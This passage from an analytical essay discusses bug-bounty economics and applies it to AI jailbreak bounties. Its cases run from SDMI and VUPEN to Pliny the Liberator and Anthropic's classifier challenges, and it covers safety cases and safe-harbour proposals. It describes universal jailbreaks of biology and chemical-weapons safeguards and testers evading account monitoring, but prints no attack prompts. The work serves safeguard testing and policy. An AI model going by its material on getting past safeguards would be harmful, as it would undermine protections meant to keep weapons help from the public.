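Although the researchers had refused the money, an SDMI official, Matthew Oppenheim, wrote to Felten in April 2001 that publishing would break the contest's terms and could lead to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law against defeating copy protection. In *RIAA Challenges SDMI Attack*, Oppenheim (2001) argued that one of the watermarks was already in commercial use and that the paper would help people remove it. He did not deny that the attacks worked. He offered to discuss ways of sharing the academic parts of the work, but also asked the team to withdraw the paper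 and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed.

The team withdrew the paper the day before they were due to present it, and EFF asked a court to declare that they could publish it. The paper appeared that August as *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001).

The threat of legal action had also given people a reason not to enter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*, EFF had called for a boycott, warning that entrants might expose themselves to lawsuits while helping to strengthen a system that would restrict the public's use of music. Nobody seems to know how many people followed that advice. A larger prize would have done little to persuade someone who objected to the technology itself.

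### VUPEN and Google's Chrome browser

Secrecy towards the public doesn't bother everyone. The French security company VUPEN wanted its work kept secret from Google as well.

VUPEN sold exploits, often to governments. In 2011 it claimed it could run its own code on any installation of Google's Chrome browser, despite Chrome's *sandbox*, which is meant to isolate a malicious web page from the rest of the computer. Google couldn't verify this because VUPEN had told it nothing. VUPEN's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, confirmed to KrebsOnSecurity (2011) that the company had no plans to share details with Google.

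In 2012, Google ran a contest that paid for complete working attacks on Chrome. It explained in Chromium Blog's *Pwnium* (2012) that it could learn more from these than from reports of individual bugs, because studying the attackers' techniques would help it improve Chrome's defences in general. It paid two winners $60,000 each and required them to reveal every detail of their attacks and help with the repairs.

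Greenberg (2012) reported in *Meet the Hackers Who Sell Spies the Tools to Crack Your PC* that VUPEN declined to enter, and broke Chrome at a rival contest at the same conference. Bekrar told him, in a passage reprinted in HITB's *Vupen says they wouldn't sell sandbox escape details*, that VUPEN wouldn't share its method with Google "for even $1 million". Bekrar didn't want to help Google fix that exploit or similar ones, because VUPEN was keeping them for its customers.

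Bekrar's mention of similar exploits explains why even $1 million might be too little. Suppose one exploit is worth $200,000 to a seller, and revealing it would help Google block five others worth the same. Disclosure would cost the seller $1.2 million, or 20 times Google's prize. Bekrar therefore had a real commercial reason to refuse, but he was also advertising to his customers, so his $1 million may not be a serious estimate of VUPEN's price.

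A looser NDA would not have changed VUPEN's mind, because the company objected to telling Google how its attack worked at all, and every bounty that aims to fix flaws has to ask for that. If Google's two winners had not entered, its prize could have gone unclaimed even though VUPEN broke the same browser at the same conference. Google knew about VUPEN's success only because the rival contest gave VUPEN a reason to demonstrate it.

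### Pliny the Liberator

The most cited AI case is also the hardest to check. Pliny the Liberator is a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing methods that work on newly released models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that he and others advanced through the levels of Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 because of a website fault, without jailbreaking the model.

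He reportedly said that he would make a serious attempt only if Anthropic publicly released the challenge data. That would be consistent with the views he and a colleague, John V, expressed in an interview summarized in Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*. They stressed the importance of open-source data, described their hacking group as committed to "radical transparency", and argued that developers often misapply the word "safety" to changes that make a model less capable. Someone with these views might not want to strengthen a classifier for any fee, especially if the company kept the results.

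In July 2026 Pliny reportedly claimed to have an unpublished universal jailbreak. This report relies on second-hand accounts of both that claim and his condition for the challenge, and nobody appears to have confirmed the jailbreak publicly. The claim adds little evidence about any company's safeguards, because a well-known jailbreaker gains attention from making it whether or not it is true.

He may not have taken part, but another team found a universal jailbreak and claimed Anthropic's $20,000 prize. Losing one famous person matters less when others with similar skills take part, and would matter more in a small private programme, where he might be one of the few people able to win.

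### Why the companies want these terms

AI companies have a much better reason for secrecy than SDMI, which was protecting music sales, because a published method for getting detailed help with a biological weapon could contribute to deaths. Test questions can also reveal which steps a weapon-maker would find difficult, and a successful entrant receives dangerous answers. Vetting entrants limits how many strangers see this material.

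An NDA also gives the company time to fix a bypass before attackers learn about it. That justifies a delay, but Anthropic forbids testers to publish bypasses even after it has resolved them. The better argument for a longer ban is that the same method may work on other companies' models, or on an older version still in use. Anthropic can give permission to publish, but a researcher deciding whether to enter can't count on it.

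Barring entrants from publishing the questions and the classifiers' details is also meant to stop others from tuning their attacks to the test or studying the defences before applying. If a company had to follow a fixed marking rule, with no discretion, it would encourage more of the very long answers that gained marks through volume in Anthropic's 2024 test.

These terms bind only the people who accept them, so they don't protect the public from somebody who finds a bypass outside the programme and publishes it the same day. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because one stated aim of its programme is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Stricter conditions for using that channel may lead more people to choose another.

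Anthropic also opened its February 2025 challenge to everyone, even though the questions were about chemical weapons. So a company can run an open test on a dangerous subject if it chooses the questions carefully. Whether an open test on biology would be safe depends on what the questions and answers would reveal.

### What bug hunters complain about

No published study seems to measure how many top researchers NDAs deter. Such a study would be hard to run because people who read the terms and decide not to apply rarely tell anyone. Some indirect evidence from software bounties suggests that secrecy is not most hunters' main complaint.

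In the surveys by Akgul and colleagues, the most serious difficulties were communication problems, such as unresponsive companies and disputes over reports. Hunters also cared much less about reputation than about money, so uncertainty about payment probably matters more to most of them than losing the right to publish.

That makes Anthropic's reason for limiting entry more persuasive. If hunters dislike slow responses most, a programme that admits 200 people and answers them promptly could get more useful work than one that admits 2,000 and leaves them waiting.

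Academics and well-known jailbreakers are more likely than ordinary bug hunters to care about publishing, but there are too few of them to change a survey average much. Felten's team beat most of SDMI's technologies, yet it would have been only nine people in a survey of hundreds.

### Safe harbour and coordinated disclosure

Researchers who reject a bounty's terms can still test a model as ordinary customers, but doing so may break the company's rules. The company could then close their accounts or, at worst, sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) and to protect researchers from losing their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

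A malicious user could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who follow the rules for responsible disclosure. They also suggest letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, help decide who gets access. Applicants would still be vetted, but the company whose product is being tested would no longer control the whole process. That could help qualified people who are not on good terms with the company.

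A safe harbour wouldn't pay anyone, so it would mostly help people who already want to do the work. For them it reduces the expected cost of searching. If a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of losing an account and a body of work worth $20,000, removing that risk is worth $1,000 to her, about the price of seven hours of the specialist's time.

A follow-up by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), deals more directly with secrecy. It proposes standard reports for AI flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every developer it may affect. The shared infrastructure would be useful for bypasses that work on several companies' models, because a tester under one company's NDA may not be free to report them to the others.

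It also fits with *coordinated disclosure*, the usual practice in software security. A finder tells the affected companies privately, gives them an agreed time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. If waiting cost the specialist a fifth of the $10,000 she would gain from publishing, *B* would be $8,000, and she could justify 41 hours of searching, compared with 45 under immediate publication and 25 under a permanent ban.

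A researcher who bypasses a model's biology safeguards might have to leave the working prompts and the model's answers out of her published paper, even after the flaw is fixed. The paper would then be less useful to other specialists, but she could still get credit for showing that the safeguards had failed.

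## Designing a bounty, and stating its result, with attackers' incentives in view

Letting finders publish makes a bounty more attractive, but not enough for a $50,000 reward to compete with a $2.5 million attacker payoff. To get more from a limited budget, a company can let the reward grow until somebody claims it, build its product so that most flaws are worth more to report than to exploit, or pay people for searching as well as for finding flaws. It can also state which attackers its result covers, which costs almost nothing.

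### A reward that rises until somebody claims it

Schechter suggested that a company that doesn't know how hard a flaw is to find should start with a low reward and raise it over time. The tester who can find the flaw most cheaply can't wait for the reward to rise too far, because once it exceeds the next tester's costs, that tester has a reason to find the flaw and report it first. This keeps the company from overpaying, and the reward at which somebody reports the flaw roughly indicates how hard it was to find.

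Ozment illustrated this with an imaginary software company whose reward starts at $100 and returns to $100 after each report. He says the reward grows by $1 a day, but he calculates it at $1 an hour. After ten hours, when the reward is $110, a tester reports a minor fault and earns a tenth of it, $11. Two months later, after 14 days without a report, the reward is $436. The company then releases the product and sets a new starting reward of $250. After 32 days without a report, the reward reaches $1,018, the figure in the company's press release. At $1 a day, it would have reached $282.

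The cost of such a scheme is fairly predictable. If the reward starts at *R₀* and grows by *r* a day for *T* days, and people make *N* reports that earn the full reward, the company pays at most:

rT + NR₀

Suppose the reward starts at $10,000, grows by $500 a day, and returns to $10,000 after each payout. If five people report bypasses over a year, the company pays at most $232,500. A fixed reward of $100,000 would cost $500,000 for the same five reports. The growing reward would also reach $100,000 after 180 days without a report.

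The drawback is that someone who has already found a bypass may sit on it. Each day of waiting adds *r* to her reward, but somebody else might report the same bypass first. If the chance of that is *λ* a day, she gains by waiting until the reward reaches about:

r/λ

If the bounty rises by $500 a day and the finder has a 1% daily chance of losing the bypass to someone else, she waits until the bounty reaches $50,000. If the bypass is so hard to find that the chance is only 0.1%, she waits for $500,000, which would take more than two and a half years. People would therefore hold back the hardest-to-find bypasses longest, and attackers could find and use them in the meantime.

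Testers could also agree not to report until the reward reaches a certain figure. Ozment suggests keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everyone. He warns that even an official forum for testers could help them collude. Anthropic's rule against naming other testers may make collusion harder, whatever its purpose. But outsiders need to know how many people searched, so the company should publish the number after the round ends.

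Finders may wait for a rising reward to grow, so a lack of claims during the rise is weaker evidence than a lack of claims at a fixed reward of the same size. A company could get some of the advantages of both designs by letting the reward rise to an announced maximum and then holding it there for a few months. Nobody gains by waiting once the increases stop, so a lack of claims during those months would be more informative. However, Ozment warns that a maximum discourages people from entering, so it would have to be generous.

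The company might be tempted to cheat too. If the reward had grown uncomfortably large, the company could reset the reward by having an accomplice report a flaw it already knew about. Schechter and Ozment propose that a trusted third party check the reports and pay the finders, and Ozment would also have the third party hold the money. An independent judge would also help in an ordinary bounty. If having one raised a searcher's estimate of her chance of payment from 50% to 80%, a posted $50,000 would be worth $40,000 to her instead of $25,000, not counting any credit for the find.

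### Making a flaw worth more reported than exploited

In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) redesigned the product as well as the bounty. They worked on *smart contracts*, small programs that run on a blockchain and often hold large sums of money. A Hydra contract runs several versions of the same program, called heads, which different programmers write independently. It sends every instruction to all the heads and carries it out if they agree. If they disagree, it cancels the instruction, pays a bounty to whoever sent it, and stops so that the owners can recover their money.

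An attacker who finds a flaw in one head can't steal anything with it. She can collect the bounty at once, or keep looking for a flaw that fools every head in the same way. While she looks, somebody else may report a flaw in a single head, which shuts the contract down and leaves her with nothing. Reporting is the better choice if:

bounty > V/(α × gap + 1)

Here *V* is the contract's balance, the amount an attacker would steal. The *gap* is how many times more likely an input is to break at least one head than to break the whole contract, and *α* is the honest searchers' rate of work divided by the attacker's.

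The condition comes from a race between honest searchers and the attacker. Honest searchers need a flaw in only one head, while the attacker needs one that works on all of them, so honest searchers succeed *α × gap* times as fast. If the gap is 99 and both sides work equally hard, the attacker wins one race in 100. With $1 million at stake, waiting is worth $10,000 on average to the attacker, who does better by claiming any bounty larger than that.

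| Gap | Smallest bounty if both sides work equally hard | Smallest bounty if the attacker works ten times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $167,000 | $667,000 |
| 75 | $13,200 | $118,000 |
| 4,400 | $227 | $2,270 |

These gaps come from a NASA experiment with independently written programs. The programs often failed on the same inputs, so a majority vote among three of them made some kinds of failure only about five times less likely. Requiring all three to agree worked much better, because all three failed together at least 75 times less often than a single program did. Breidenbach and colleagues calculate an average gap of 4,400. They also reviewed nine expensive smart contract failures and judged that their design would probably have prevented six.

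The design doesn't help once an attacker has a flaw that fools every head. She will exploit it unless the bounty is larger than the balance. A large gap makes such flaws rare, but doesn't change what she does when she has one.

A company could pay for a flaw in a single layer of its AI safeguards, such as a prompt that gets past a model's refusal training but not its classifier. For an attacker who has a payoff of $1 million and works as hard as the honest searchers, a $50,000 reward would be enough if the gap were more than 19. For a payoff of $2.5 million, the gap would have to be more than 49.

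In a shorter account, *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues explain that the method requires versions of a program that fail at least partly independently, and a program that can safely stop. AI safeguards meet these requirements only in part. If a company builds its layers of safeguards from the same model or training examples, one way of disguising a harmful request may get past every layer.

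The layers' arrangement also matters. In Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, a check that uses little compute decides which cases go to a better one. A prompt that the first check wrongly clears never reaches the second, so the two can't give conflicting results about it. Getting Hydra's benefit would require every layer to examine every exchange, which takes more compute and blocks more harmless questions. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless questions, independently of one another, together they block about 3%.

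Stopping is even harder, because a chat service can end one conversation but can't shut down for everyone whenever two layers disagree. An attacker can try again, and someone else's report hurts her only if the company's repair also fixes the flaw she found. If it usually doesn't, she loses little by waiting, and the bounty would have to be much larger than the formula gives.

Still, a company could estimate the gap from records it already has. If 5,000 red-teaming attempts got past at least one layer and 50 got past all of them, the gap for attempts of that kind would be a factor of 100. The gap would be smaller for an attacker who designed each attempt to beat every layer at once.

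### The best bounty when attackers are searching too

The model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* treats a bounty as one side's prize in a race. The company sets the reward, honest and malicious hackers decide how hard to search, and the first to find the flaw takes everything. In simplified notation, the best reward for a severe flaw is:

R = ½(T + cV − B) − S

*T* is what the company would lose if an attacker found the flaw first. As before, *V* is the attacker payoff and *B* is the value of recognition. *c* compares the search costs of attackers and honest hackers, and is above 1 if attackers' costs are lower. *S* is a deduction that depends on how many people are searching and shrinks as a severe flaw becomes more likely to exist.

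An extra $100,000 of attacker payoff raises the best reward by $50,000 if attackers and researchers have the same search costs, and by $100,000 if attackers' costs are half those of researchers. Bounties would therefore need to be larger if AI tools helped attackers more than researchers.

Under the formula, a company doesn't have to match the attacker payoff, because the bounty works by getting an honest person to the flaw first. But the model assumes that each hacker is honest or malicious from the start, so nobody in it finds a flaw and then decides whether to report or sell it. Half the payoff may be too little for someone making that decision. The formula will also set the reward too low for biology bypasses, since *T* includes only the company's own losses.

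Recognition partly replaces cash. If a company gives finders credit worth $10,000 to them, the best cash reward falls by $5,000. The finder is still $5,000 better off, although the company may have to spend something to provide the credit. If an NDA instead took away credit worth $10,000, a company following this formula would raise the reward by only $5,000, so the bounty would be worth $5,000 less to finders.

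In the model, a company running a private programme maximises its profit by inviting fewer experts than the expected number of attackers, but it should invite more as that number grows. A company that also wants to use an unclaimed reward as evidence may do better to invite more people, particularly if they bring different ideas.

### Paying for the search as well as the result

Hourly pay lets a company test for bypasses that cost more to find than the bounty is worth. Suppose a bypass would take $200,000 of skilled work to find on average. Nobody will look for it to earn an effective $37,000, but a company could hire specialists for 2,000 hours at $150 an hour, or $300,000 in total. If discoveries come at random, the chance of missing it is:

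m = e^(−X/C)

Here *X* is the amount spent on searching and *C* is the average cost of finding the bypass. Spending $300,000 leaves a 22% chance of missing it, and $600,000 leaves 5%. If the specialists all try the same ideas, the real chance of missing it will be higher.

A reward of more than $200,000 might attract the same amount of searching and would cost nothing if nobody succeeded, but the company would be less sure how much searching took place.

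People on a flat wage may stop trying hard, so Clymer and colleagues would add a bonus. In their example, contractors earn more for raising the company's estimate of the risk further, and the company drops those who do much worse than the others. The company also runs a bounty to bring in a wider range of people. A partial wage can also extend a bounty hunter's search. Paying the specialist $100 an hour would triple the time she could justify, just as enjoyment did in the earlier example.

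Smaller awards for partial bypasses encourage people who doubt they can find a universal one. Schechter's proposed market, as Ozment describes it, advertises a single reward and pays fixed fractions of it for lesser flaws, such as four-fifths for a fairly serious flaw and a tenth for a minor one. Setting these fractions in advance would make payment easier to predict than leaving partial awards to the company's discretion.

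The fraction of the reward paid for a partial bypass has to be large enough that people don't hold the bypass back. Suppose somebody has a narrow bypass and a 20% chance of turning it into a universal one worth $50,000. Ignoring the extra work, keeping it is worth an expected $10,000 to her. An award of $2,000 won't persuade her to report it now unless she can also claim the larger reward later. But if the company paid $40,000 for the narrow bypass, she would have little reason to go further.

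Ozment would also give finders public credit. When the company fixes a flaw, it names the finder by pseudonym, and the third party can confirm the finder's real identity to an employer if asked. This could suit biology bypasses, because it gives finders some credit without revealing their methods. Fuller publication could follow after a delay. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* notes that when a company can repair flaws almost at once, it gains less from controlling when people disclose them. That weakens the case for a long ban on disclosure unless the bypass also works on other models.

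### What can go wrong with very large rewards

To match the $2.5 million payoff of the small state programme, a company would have to post about $3.6 million if searchers thought they had a 70% chance of being paid. Four successful claims, the same as the number of universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's last-generation classifiers, would cost more than $14 million. A large company might be able to pay that, but the same money would buy about 95,000 hours of work at $150 an hour, and a state could offer more.

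Large rewards also tempt the company's own staff. Ozment warns that an engineer could plant a flaw for an outside tester to report, then share the reward. Suppose the engineer would get half, and has a 10% chance of being caught and losing the equivalent of $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the engineer's $25,000 share of a $50,000 bounty but far less than the $1.25 million share of a $2.5 million bounty. Sums in the millions can persuade a trusted insider, as they did Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker.

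Ozment suggests deterring engineers from planting flaws through legal penalties and sting operations, in which security staff pose as testers and try to recruit them. He doubts that a company could remove the risk completely. A planted flaw would also spoil the evidence, since a bounty claim based on it would show only that an insider could weaken the safeguards.

A bounty may lead people to find bypasses that end up with attackers. Suppose a very large reward persuades 50 people to look and three of them find the same bypass. If the company pays only the first, the other two have a working method and no reward. All three could sell it until the company fixes the bypass. Ozment suggests holding back part of the reward if someone exploits the flaw before it is repaired. That would discourage the winner from selling only if a sale brought in less than the amount held back, and it wouldn't deter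 the two who weren't paid. Paying later finders a share would help, as would fixing bypasses quickly.

These problems are good reasons to limit how far a reward is raised and to put some of the money into hourly pay instead. But evidence that higher pay draws better researchers still supports moderate increases, especially if the current reward is too low to get a skilled person to start searching.

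### Wording the result

A company that reports "no universal jailbreak was found" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. With invented figures, and the earlier example of a posted $50,000 that is worth $37,000 to a specialist, a fuller statement might read:

> From March to August, 120 testers spent about 4,000 hours looking for one method that would make the model answer all eight biology questions. The longest search by one tester took 300 hours. The company chose the testers from applicants, and 15 of those chosen had previously broken a comparable system. They attacked the same safeguards that apply to customers, and signed an agreement not to publish their findings. The company offered $50,000 for each new method, and estimates that this was worth about $37,000 to a successful tester after allowing for disputed claims and the ban on publication. Nobody found a method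 that worked on all eight questions, though six people got answers to at least three. The result makes it less likely that an amateur with less than $30,000, and no more skill than these testers, could find or buy such a method. It provides little evidence about states, criminals who could gain much more than $37,000, or methods that get answers to only some of the questions.

The length of the longest search and the number of experienced testers help a reader judge how much evidence the 4,000 hours provide. The company should also explain how it estimated the hours and the effective reward, and give ranges if it is unsure. It could add the likelihood ratio for a specified attacker, so readers with different starting beliefs can work out how much to revise them.

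Anthropic has already published several of these details for its production-grade classifiers, including the hours and the maximum reward. A statement like the one above would add an estimate of what that maximum was actually worth to entrants and which attackers it could be expected to outbid.

A marketing department will like the last two sentences of the statement least, but publishing them doesn't help attackers, because a state already knows that its budget is larger than $37,000.

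### Incentives in safety documents

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the company pays large sums to testers who get past the safeguards in the way a real attacker would have to, which includes avoiding the monitoring that would get an account banned. The testers can't own shares in the company, because shareholders might profit if the model passed.

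The example leaves out how large the sums have to be and what to compare them with. It also presents paying bounty entrants only when they succeed as a proper incentive, but whether it is one depends on the reward and the odds of winning it.

Clymer and colleagues also show how a company can use test results to estimate risk. The company records how many harmful requests each tester gets answered over time. It then adds the time spent getting past the safeguards to the time a novice would need with an unguarded model. Suppose a novice needs answers to 120 questions and can use two a day, so the project takes 60 days. If each answer takes three extra hours to extract, the safeguards add 360 hours, or 45 eight-hour days, for a total of 105 days. The company then estimates how many novices would give up before then. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

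Weak incentives can distort this calculation. If bounty hunters stop after 20 hours because the prize isn't worth more of their time, the company has to guess what they would have achieved in 360 hours. A steep rise in answers after hour 50, once somebody had found a universal method, would not appear in the data. Hourly pay would help by keeping people at work longer.

The safety case requires testing to continue after release, and Clymer and colleagues suggest a bounty as one way to do this. In their example simulation, the risk passed the company's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a response within one month would have been soon enough. But that depends on someone reporting the jailbreak to the company, and whether they do depends on what they gain by reporting it.

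The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards and recommends involving third parties, such as bug bounty platforms, in gathering the evidence. Clymer and colleagues say they took many of their recommendations about the red team's members, incentives and resources from the third step of this plan.

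In September 2025, according to Professional Security, the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggested best-practice principles for what they call safeguard bypass bounty programmes, drawing partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they thought the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could be useful in the way that vulnerability disclosure is for ordinary software. A bounty can help developers find and fix flaws in this way even if an unclaimed reward would prove very little about the safeguards.

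Of the company documents, Anthropic's paper on its 2024 test comes closest to addressing attackers' incentives, because it concedes that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. How strong they need to be depends on the attacker. A reward large enough to outbid a novice with $30,000 may be far too small to outbid the small state programme.
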